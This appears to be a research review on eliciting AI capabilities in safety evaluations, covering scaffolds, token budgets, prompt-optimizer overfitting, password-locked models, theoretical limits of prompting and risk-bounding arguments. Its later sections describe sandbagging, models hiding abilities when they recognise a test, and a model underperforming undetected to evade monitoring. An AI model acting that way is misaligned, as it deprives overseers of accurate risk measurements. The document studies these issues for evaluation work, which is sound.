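The last column is needed because a software fault stopped some of the Claude runs, mostly with the team and plan-first scaffolds, and the first two columns leave those runs out. Leaving them out may exaggerate the gaps, since the fault occurred when a model fetched a web page and the lost runs may have involved harder questions. For Opus on Level 2, it is safer to treat the gap as a range from 14 to 28 points.

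Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps between the simple loop and the team scaffold. This held for the Claude models on Level 1, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. But on Level 2, Opus had the largest gap, scoring 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the team. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, hardly changed. The team scaffold clearly helped all three Claude models on Level 2, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. An evaluator can't assume that a stronger model needs less elicitation, or that a scaffold that works for one model family will work for another.

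The scaffolds also had different tools, which may explain some of the Opus gap. The simple loop had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. The comparison with the Stanford figures is also rough, because subtracting the worst score from the best tends to give a larger number than measuring improvement over a standard prompt.

The better scaffolds did not need more tool calls. On Level 2, models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with the simple loop and about six with the plan-first scaffold. Gemini with the plan-first scaffold was the most accurate combination, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. However, Haiku scored only 22.6% on Level 1 with the same scaffold.

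### Giving the model more tokens

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task, counting both those it reads and those it writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the AI security company Irregular, tested much higher caps. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cyberattack exercises and had earlier work summarized when it no longer fit in the model's memory. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens but not with a cap of 10 million. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

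Each doubling of the budget T added roughly the same amount to the success rate:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂ T,

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.3 doublings, while the next 4.3 would take the budget to a billion. Further gains therefore get expensive quickly, especially when an evaluator has to repeat many tasks several times.

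AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts these gains into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models on cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Small budgets particularly affect long tasks. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

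Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published budgets with larger ones. The average gain was 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 11.7 on FrontierMath, although the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gains varied widely. The gain was only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that evaluators already run with up to 16 million tokens. On the cyber exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

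The scoring in these experiments was generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the researchers counted the task as solved if any of them was correct. In some runs, including all the cyber ones, the model was also told whether it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may have to wait much longer to find out.

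### An estimate from 2023

The idea that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To compare improvements on different benchmarks, they used a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with some technique, and a model without the technique would need computation C′ to match it, the gain is C′/C. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine outscored GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

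Davidson and colleagues surveyed tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. They measured each technique's gain by how many times more training compute would improve the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques had gains of more than 5 times, and some more than 20. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of more than 9 times on many benchmarks. Worked examples had a gain of more than 26 times on one set of language tasks, but less elsewhere. The survey did not estimate a gain for automated prompt search.

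They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure because they pieced the estimates together from other papers. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as capable overall as one with that much more training. Developers now build several of these techniques, including reasoning and tool use, into their models, so an evaluator should not expect another five- to twentyfold gain over a 2026 model's standard performance.

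The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a different estimate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. A model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it answers to reach the same score. At that rate, AISI's twentyfold increase in tokens would be equivalent to about eight times as much training computation. The conversion is rough because the rate varies by task. MIRI also found that scores eventually stopped rising with more tokens, whereas scores on most of AISI's cyber tests were still rising.

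### Evidence from dangerous tasks

Most of the evidence on prompt optimizers comes from benchmarks of harmless tasks. AISI's cyber results concern a dangerous ability, but they measure the effect of a larger budget, not better prompt wording.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested prompt changes on hacking exercises. They gave 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students to Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight model. After each failure, the same model read the transcript, rewrote the prompt for that challenge and tried again. With eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline of 58%. Under the same budget, rewriting the prompt worked better than retrying with the same prompt, fine-tuning the model on its own successes or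 redesigning the agent's workflow.

Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts, because the 58% is for a single try. The method also needs a target that allows retries, which rules out, for example, an account that locks after a few wrong passwords. The model rewrote the prompt separately for each challenge, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search would find one prompt that helps with new challenges.

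*CyberEvolver* (2026) reports a related result for four newer open-weight models on three cyber benchmarks. Raising the number of plain attempts from 4 to 16 improved results by only 1.4%, while an agent that revised itself after failures beat the 16 attempts by 13.6% on average. An evaluator who repeats a test until the score levels off may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

There is less evidence in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used prompts without worked examples for its fixed-answer tests and counted refusals as zero in a longer virology test. Optimized prompts might have raised the models' scores, but we can't tell by how much from those results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews trials of how much successive models help people with biological tasks and finds a dip for Claude Opus 4.6. Poor elicitation could explain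 the dip, since a model that recognizes such a trial may underperform in it.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that results from harmless tasks do not readily carry over to misuse, because ordinary studies measure the average benefit to typical users, while the risk of misuse depends on how much a determined attacker could gain. Its review found few experiments on harmful uses, and many of those had too few participants or no proper control group.

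## Does the gain hold on new questions?

The best-scoring prompt in a search usually scores lower on new questions than it did during the search. Some of this drop would occur even if all the prompts were equally good. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% with each of ten prompts, and an evaluator tests each prompt on a different set of 100 questions. Chance will typically move each score about five points above or below 50%, and the best of the ten scores will be about 58% on average.

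A high score partly reflects a good prompt and partly good luck, so an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring prompt also tends to pick a lucky one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Luck is likely to add more to the winning score as the optimizer compares more prompts.

### The size of the chance gain

In practice, an optimizer runs its prompts on the same questions. This removes some of the noise, because a hard question lowers every prompt's score. What matters then is how much a new prompt's score differs from the starting prompt's on each question. Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences, n the number of questions and k the number of prompts compared. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate that if no prompt is truly better than the starting one, the winner will still appear to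 gain about

σ · √(2 ln k) / √n.

Halving this noise takes four times as many questions. The estimate holds only if the errors are roughly normally distributed and independent across prompts. Optimizers produce most prompts by revising earlier ones, and a revised prompt tends to fail on the same questions as the original, so the number of independent comparisons may be well below k, the number of prompts compared.

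The factor √(2 ln k) is also too high when k is small. For four prompts it is 1.67, but the correct value for independent normal errors is 1.03 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). For 16 prompts it is 2.35, but the correct value is 1.77.

Giummarra and colleagues applied the formula to searches with GEPA and SkillOpt on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. SkillOpt edits a document of advice that the model reads before each question, and accepts an edit only if the score on a validation set rises. In one search, GEPA compared nine prompts on 100 HotpotQA questions, and σ was 0.181. The formula gives 0.181 × 2.10 / 10 = 0.038, or 3.8 points. The winning prompt had gained only 1.3 points. On 500 new questions, it scored 0.8 points below the starting prompt, which is not a significant difference.

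The researchers also simulated the chance gain. They shifted the actual per-question differences to average zero, resampled them with random signs and kept the best of k results, then repeated this 20,000 times. For the same search, the median simulated gain was 2.6 points, well below the formula's 3.8 but still twice the observed gain. The table gives the results for all four searches, in points. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

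| Search | Questions (n) | Candidates (k) | Formula | Simulated median | Validation gain | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 5.9 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.2 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

Both optimizers gained six points in validation on MATH-500, but only GEPA's gain held on new questions. SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 questions, so chance alone would typically have produced a six-point gain. GEPA compared only three prompts on 100 questions, so its gain was less likely to be due to chance.

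Giummarra and colleagues checked the 18 test questions whose scores went from wrong to right with GEPA's prompt, which instructed the model to give only the final answer. On 12 of them, the model had previously run out of tokens before giving a final answer. On the other six, its answer had been correct but in a format that the scoring program rejected.

A validation gain well above the noise can also disappear on new questions. On a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on 100 HotpotQA validation questions, but on 500 new questions its final document scored 3.2 points lower than a plain one-line prompt. SkillOpt's starting document scored only 62% in validation, while the plain prompt scored 82% on the new questions. Much of the gain may therefore have come from fixing a poor starting document.

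### Keeping questions out of the search

An evaluator can avoid an inflated score by testing the winning prompt on held-out questions. Luck on those questions did not affect the choice of prompt, so the score is about as likely to be too low as too high. Held-out questions are needed even though the model's weights never change, because, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, the bias comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data.

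The questions used to search for a prompt must be kept strictly separate from those used to test it. In an experiment for *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) let an optimizer use the test questions as feedback, and accuracy on those questions reached 95.3%. When they withheld the questions from the optimizer, accuracy was 73.4%.

Comparing many finished prompts on the test set brings back the winner's curse. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, 25 of them from optimizers. They scored each prompt by the model's lowest accuracy across eight identity groups. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, but chance alone would have given the best of 36 a gain of about 2.7 points.

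To calculate the chance figure, they redrew the test comments at random 4,000 times. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's gain on the original test from its gain on the redrawn comments and recorded the largest difference. Using the same draw for every prompt accounts for the similarity between prompts, which the formula ignores.

A held-out score is noisy. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 new questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about six points.

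### How much of the gain survives

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a revision whenever it scored better. With 16 questions for choosing revisions, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Validation scores from established optimizers also overstated the gain, by as much as 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2 with 16 validation questions.

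After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of revisions were true improvements, depending on the model and task. A search can easily accept a harmful revision. One that is worse than the current prompt by one standard error will still look better about one time in six. When it does, its measured gain will overstate its true effect by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

The drop was smaller in the main experiments by Mitra and Mahmud, where GPT-5 rewrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks. On average, the 17 edited prompts gained 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions. Validation scores rose in 12 of the 17 runs, but the test score fell by one question in three of those runs. The validation sets had at most 32 questions. The optimizer also used these questions as feedback, so some of the difference may come from prompts that fit them too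 closely.

A prompt edit can change many answers while barely changing the score. On a 49-question test about hearsay in US law, one edited prompt corrected eight answers and made nine others wrong. The score fell by only two points, but a third of the answers had changed. The standard deviation of the per-question changes (σ) was therefore about 0.59, and the standard error of the difference in scores was more than eight points. A true improvement of five points would be hard to detect on a test like this.

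Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a larger drop in the gain. They used GEPA to improve the two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Each report got a score from 0 to 1 for citation quality, or 0 if its answer was wrong. The average rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks, and from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about new topics. The new prompts were clearly better, but the gain on the validation tasks was more than two and a half times the gain on the new ones.

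Nearly half of the text in the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers, but the prompts gained only 0.090 on those questions, about as much as on new ones. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain the gain. The validation tasks also covered different topics from the training tasks, so copied answers could hardly have raised the validation score.

Lumer and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is selection noise, which comes from the small number of tasks and from judge models whose ratings vary. Two more searches with different random seeds support this. All three searches improved the score on new tasks, by 0.107 on average, but the difference between the validation gain and the test gain ranged from 0.034 to 0.160.

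### Harder questions and other models

A held-out set usually contains more questions of the same kind, so a prompt that does well on it may still fail when the task changes. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts on logic puzzles about three objects and tested them on puzzles about five or seven. With a fixed request for step-by-step reasoning, the small model Phi-3.5 Mini solved 57.0% of the five-object deduction puzzles. It solved 46.1% with prompts from TextGrad and 43.4% with prompts from REVOLVE, a related optimizer. On puzzles about tracking five shuffled objects, however, Llama 3.1 8B did better with TextGrad's prompts (69.7%) than with the fixed request (58.8%).

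Fu and colleagues blame rules that are too narrow. After a counting error, an optimizer might add a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables, although a rule to list every item before counting would help with any counting question. As these patches accumulate, the prompt gets longer and less of it applies to a new question. Their optimizer, TextReg, discards corrections tied to particular examples and favors rules that keep recurring. It did much better than TextGrad on the five-object deduction puzzles with Phi-3.5 Mini, but its score of 57.9% was barely higher than the score with the fixed request.

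The change of model may also have contributed to these losses, because Fu and colleagues optimized all the prompts on one Qwen model and tested them on four others. Marchenko and Somov found that a change of model can be enough to eliminate a gain. Four of their prompts significantly improved the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B on the group it had handled worst. None of these gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made at least one of those models significantly worse. By contrast, GEPA prompts still raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores when Agrawal and colleagues moved them from Qwen3 8B.

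### What theory can guarantee

Learning theory can limit how much worse a prompt will do on new questions of the same kind. One such limit, a PAC-Bayes bound, depends on how probable the prompt's wording is. Before the search, the evaluator chooses a language model that gives each possible prompt p a probability P(p). If the search uses m questions, then with probability of at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √( [ln(1/P(p)) + ln(m/δ)] / 2m ).

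Short, natural prompts have high probabilities. There are few of them, so a search is unlikely to find one that scores well by luck, and the bound is tighter.

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used an optimizer to minimize a related bound on error in a hate-speech test, with a few hundred examples at most. The resulting prompt was "Is this hate speech?" Its error bound was 46.8%, barely better than a coin flip, but its actual error on new examples was 11.2%. For a wordier prompt optimized for accuracy, the bound was above 100% and so guaranteed nothing, though the actual error was 14.1%. Madras and colleagues note that bounds published by Akinwande and colleagues in 2023 were often within a few points of the true error but required much more data.

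Such bounds are of little use for the long prompts GEPA often writes. The two winning prompts for the research agent together had 3,611 words. Even if a language model gave each word a probability of one half, the search would need more than 1,250 questions for the square-root term to fall below 100%.

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) distinguishes error caused by too few examples from error caused by the limits of prompting itself. More examples reduce only the first kind.

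### What small tests miss

Both kinds of error seem to occur in an experiment in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026). A panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, each with a different role, judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. A search based on GEPA rewrote the role prompts. Two of the resulting versions each got 16 of 24 development questions right, so there was no reason to prefer either one. On 120 new questions, however, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, compared with 53.3% for the original prompts. There is some doubt even about these results, since repeated runs of the original prompts differed by about three points.

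The panel also got 49 of the 120 questions wrong with the original prompts and with all seven alternatives. The best version fixed seven answers, all on questions where the panel had previously abstained, and no other version solved a question that this one missed. Ji attributes the remaining errors to the panel's design, in which the members share one model and the same evidence, and a fixed rule combines their votes. However, the search tried only seven alternatives and could not change the voting rule, so the model might answer some of the 49 questions correctly in a different setup.

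Many safety tests are too small to detect modest differences. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight common sets of test prompts. If one model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and another half as often, a set of 250 prompts has a 15% chance of detecting the difference, and a set of 2,100 has a 59% chance. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. These sets measure unsafe answers, which are rare, so a test of ability may need fewer questions.

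Prompt search on a small test can overstate a model's ability and also miss some of it. Suppose an optimizer compares 20 prompts on 50 questions about a dangerous skill, with a per-question standard deviation of 0.3 and independent errors. If all the prompts are equally good, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about eight points better than the starting prompt. If one prompt is five points better than the rest, the optimizer will choose it only about 28% of the time.

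Missing the better prompt may be a more serious error than overstating the winner's score, since *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that overlooking a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Scoring the winner on new questions corrects the overstatement on average, but it does not recover a better prompt that the search has already rejected.

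## Can prompt search show the most a model can do?

A prompt search can show that a model has an ability, but a failed search can't show that the model lacks it. This follows from what it means for a model to have an ability, so it would be true even with unlimited test questions and no statistical noise.

### Having an ability and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. The paper's example is translating single French words into English. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable because the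 model still has to know the words, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because a model that knew no French could look up the answers.

Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from the developer if some prompt would elicit it but the developer does not know that prompt. The capability may not be hidden from an attacker who has found the prompt. Their definition leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, which matter when users can train the model themselves.

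The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed another definition in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On both definitions, a model that has learned a dangerous procedure but refuses to describe it has the capability. An evaluator using Harding and Sharadin's definition has to judge whether the model was trying, which is unclear from a wrong answer alone, while one using the definition by Greenblatt and colleagues has to judge how much the prompt contributed. A prompt optimizer selects prompts only by score, so it may keep a prompt that gets the model to try or one that gives the answer away.

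### What a success or a failure proves

Let R be the set of reasonable prompts within the evaluator's limits, s(p) again the model's true average score with prompt p, and t the score that counts as having the ability. The model has the ability if

s(p) ≥ t for at least one p in R,

and lacks it if

s(p) < t for every p in R.

One successful prompt shows that a model can reach a given score. But a search tests only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and an untested one might score higher. The best score found is therefore only a lower bound on the most the model can do.

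A score found by prompt search is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the winning prompt doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. Suppose an evaluator is testing a model on laboratory problems and uses a stronger model to rewrite the prompts. After a few failures, the stronger model adds a paragraph explaining why a certain reaction fails at low temperatures. The tested model's score rises, but the knowledge came from the rewriter. Held-out questions would not expose this error, because the paragraph also helps with new questions about the same reaction. GEPA's standing instruction to put niche facts into the prompt makes this error more likely.

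Many prompts fall between a role instruction and a dictionary. A reminder to check each calculation supplies almost nothing, while a ten-step procedure for the task may supply most of the skill. To see how much the prompt supplies, an evaluator can delete the task-specific sentences and repeat the test, or try the prompt on a model that clearly lacks the ability. If that model also does well, the prompt is probably supplying the ability. The score may still be relevant to misuse, since an attacker could also combine the model that wrote the prompt with the weaker model being tested, but it measures what the two can do together rather than what the weaker model can do alone.

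A failed search is weaker evidence than a success, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has the ability, and let d be the probability that the search would find a working prompt if the model has it. If we ignore false successes, the probability that the model has the ability after a failed search is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

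If π is 50% and d is 90%, a failure lowers the probability to 9%. If d is only 20%, the probability is still 44%.

Evaluators rarely know d. It should be high for an ability that many wordings bring out and close to zero for one that depends on an unusual string of text. A longer search doesn't help much if the optimizer never proposes the right kind of prompt. GEPA, for example, missed the prompt that raised a Qwen3 model's AIME 2025 score by seven points. Evaluators can estimate d by hiding a known ability in a model and measuring how often a search finds it.

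### Password-locked models

A password-locked model performs poorly unless the prompt contains a secret string, the password. To make one, Greenblatt and colleagues collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a weak one. They fine-tuned the strong model to give the strong answer when the prompt contained the password and the weak answer when it did not. For code and mathematics, the strong models were 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, and the weak answers came from a 1-billion-parameter model.

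The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish" or a series of chess moves, so that the model would respond only to the right one. The researchers knew the model had the ability, so they could measure how much of it a method recovered without the password.

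Suppose the password is instead a random string of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possible passwords. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 10²¹ years.

Ordinary prompts are just as numerous as the strings that might open a lock, but optimizers can search them because a partly improved prompt often scores better, which gives them something to build on. With a perfect lock, a string with seven correct tokens scores no better than one with none. GEPA would discard almost every revision, and any it accepted would have improved only by luck. Bootstrapping would collect only the problems that the weak answers happened to get right. Worked examples may not open the lock either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model to give weak answers even when the prompt included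 a correct worked example.

Real locks are likely to be less secure. An optimizer that writes natural English is more likely to try an ordinary sentence than a random string, and any prompt that breaks the lock is enough. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks, and consider the models poorly suited to testing prompting methods. The calculation therefore shows that d can be close to zero, but not how often it is. A 2025 auditing game tested prompting and other methods on models trained to hide their abilities.

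The 2024 experiments tested fine-tuning, which can change the weights so that the model gives its strong answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single high-quality demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains less information. Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, and fine-tuning could unlock abilities that had a different password.

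Poor demonstrations from the weaker model Llama 7B recovered less of the locked model's ability. The locked model did better than Llama but often fell far short of its hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's early evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an older Claude model.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors in code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reinforce.

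These results may overstate how easily other hidden abilities can be recovered. The researchers had trained the strong behavior into the models shortly before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover. They also found that very small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by later fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

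### Could theory provide the ceiling?

In principle, a mathematical proof could show that no prompt can make a model do a given task. Theorists have proved that prompts can make some models compute anything, and that for some tasks no prompt will work. These results are compatible because they concern different models and different kinds of prompt.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that prompting is "Turing-complete" by designing a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt uses an alphabet of 23 symbols to encode a program for a simple two-tape machine. The transformer writes out the program's steps, as a kind of chain of thought, until the program halts. If an ordinary Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs on the order of t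 · log t.

Qiu and colleagues chose the transformer's weights for this purpose. They assumed exact arithmetic, let the transformer write as many steps as it needed, and simplified its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Nobody knows whether a model trained on ordinary text can run such programs. Even if it could, a prompt containing the whole program would itself supply the capability, as the dictionary does.

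Other proofs use soft prompts, which consist of vectors of numbers in place of words. Someone with access to a model's internals can adjust these vectors freely, including to values that don't match any text. A related method, prefix-tuning, adds such vectors at every layer of the network. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a long enough prefix can make a single attention unit approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired. The weights in the proof are "constructed rather than trained". For an error of ε on an m-dimensional sphere, the prefix length that guarantees success grows in proportion to

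(1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²).

The proof requires m to be at least 8. At m = 8, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the prefix length guaranteed to work by about 10¹¹⁴. Shorter prefixes may work, but the theorem doesn't show when.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that a one-layer network with random weights can approximate a wide class of smooth functions when given the right soft prompt. The random weights contain no information about the function, so that information has to come from the prompt. If any prompt were allowed, even an untrained network would therefore count as having a huge range of abilities.

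*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) uses a counting argument to show that text prompts have limits. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and the prompt, question and answer are each one token long. There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign answers to the three questions but only three possible prompts, so no prompt can produce at least 24 of these assignments. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⱽ assignments and V prompts. The argument doesn't identify which tasks are unreachable, and an evaluator cares about only a few of the possible tasks.

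Petrov and colleagues also found a limit on what a prefix can change inside a model. Suppose that token i gives a share Aᵢⱼ of its attention to token j. If a prefix takes a share a of token i's attention, the share for token j becomes

Aᵢⱼ · (1 − a).

The prefix shrinks every other token's share of the first layer's attention by the same factor, so it can't change how much one word of the question gets relative to another.

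Experiments with small models fit this result. A one-layer model learned to sort numbers in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%. When another model had already learned both orders, as well as adding one or two to each number, a prefix could select any of these four skills with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix also combined two known skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached only 1% on a new task that required counting repeated numbers.

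Petrov and colleagues conclude that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a key skill. This inference would be very useful for safety testing, but the evidence for it comes from toy models. In deeper networks, a prefix can change how later layers distribute their attention, and the paper does not establish how far the limits of prefix-tuning apply to large models. The inference is even less reliable for a search over text, because text prompts are only a small subset of possible prefixes and a black-box search has no gradients to guide it. For example, the search could fail to elicit a skill that a password-locked model has.

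Training can also make some behavior impossible to produce with soft prompts. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a network trained to predict the flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. No prompt could make it predict optimally when the coins had only two possible biases. More flips narrow an ideal predictor's estimate around a single bias, but the new task requires an estimate that allows for two separate biases. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it can change how the network updates its estimate.

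In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a text prompt of limited length can get a given transformer to a given level of performance, even on a single question. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the best prompt in every case. This is a worst-case result based on transformers that encode difficult logic problems, so good prompts may be easier to find for ordinary models.

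Yu and colleagues also proved that changing the prompt can't make a transformer give every possible set of answers to certain questions. A prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the later parts of the answer. A prompt that is far too long can outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. These results are compatible with those of Qiu and colleagues, whose specially built transformer uses a different kind of attention. Yu and colleagues' results also concern the probability of one exact answer, while an attacker would accept any wording that works.

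The most worrying theorem for misuse is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). Within its framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can make the behavior more likely. The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under it as under the good one. After seven sentences, the odds favor the bad component by about ten to one.

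An evaluator can't use this result to set an upper limit on what a real model can do without knowing the model's components and their weights. The theorem also describes how a model behaves rather than what it can do, and a model that agrees to help design a weapon may still give wrong instructions. The other theorems don't give an upper limit for one trained model on one dangerous task either, because they describe specially built models, worst cases or the full range of possible tasks.

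### Bounding people and bounding the model

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of upper bound. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could get from a model by prompting it, building a scaffold or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might act in deployment, where inputs could bring out behavior that the tests did not.

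To set an upper bound on what human attackers could get a model to do, an evaluator only needs to do at least as well as those attackers would, even if the model could do more. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors working as a red team (testers who play the attacker). The team is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it stands in for, and it can read the same published research.

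Prompt search can support this kind of argument. An evaluator can use a larger budget than a typical attacker, a stronger rewriting model and a helpful-only version of the model being tested. The evaluator also has an answer key for scoring prompts, while an attacker who can't tell good biological instructions from bad ones has no reliable way to score them.

However, the evaluator has to match the attackers' combined effort. Suppose a working prompt exists and any one search has a 2% chance of finding it. The evaluator's single search will probably fail, but if 100 attackers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance is lower if they all use similar methods, but one attacker who succeeds can share the prompt with everyone else.

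Like AISI, Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as outside methods advance. This works as long as the developer keeps control of the model. Once the weights are public, no red team can substitute for all the researchers who might improve the model, and a bound based on prompts alone doesn't cover fine-tuning.

Prompt search is much less useful for bounding what a model might do by itself. Redwood Research argues that prompting a helpful-only model is enough if the developer can list the reasons it might underperform and show that helpful-only training removes most of them and that the rest are unlikely. An aversion to harmful tasks would probably appear during that training, so the developer could remove it. A sandbagging model, however, might underperform only on a few tasks that matter most to its goals, and this behavior could survive the training.

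When it published the argument, Redwood Research thought models weren't yet capable of such targeted sandbagging. This is less reassuring now that GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when told to evade monitoring. If a model hides an ability whenever it recognizes a test, a prompt optimizer faces the same problem as with a password. Scores may stay low until a prompt happens to convince the model that the situation is real. The cue might also be outside the text that the optimizer can change, such as the presence of real customers or a long work history.

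Redwood Research's alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, but this can also fail. If the developer has only ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training, the model might sandbag on just one of the other five. Human demonstrations may also be worse than the model's own methods. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A prompt optimizer that writes sensible, human-like advice could miss such strategies too.

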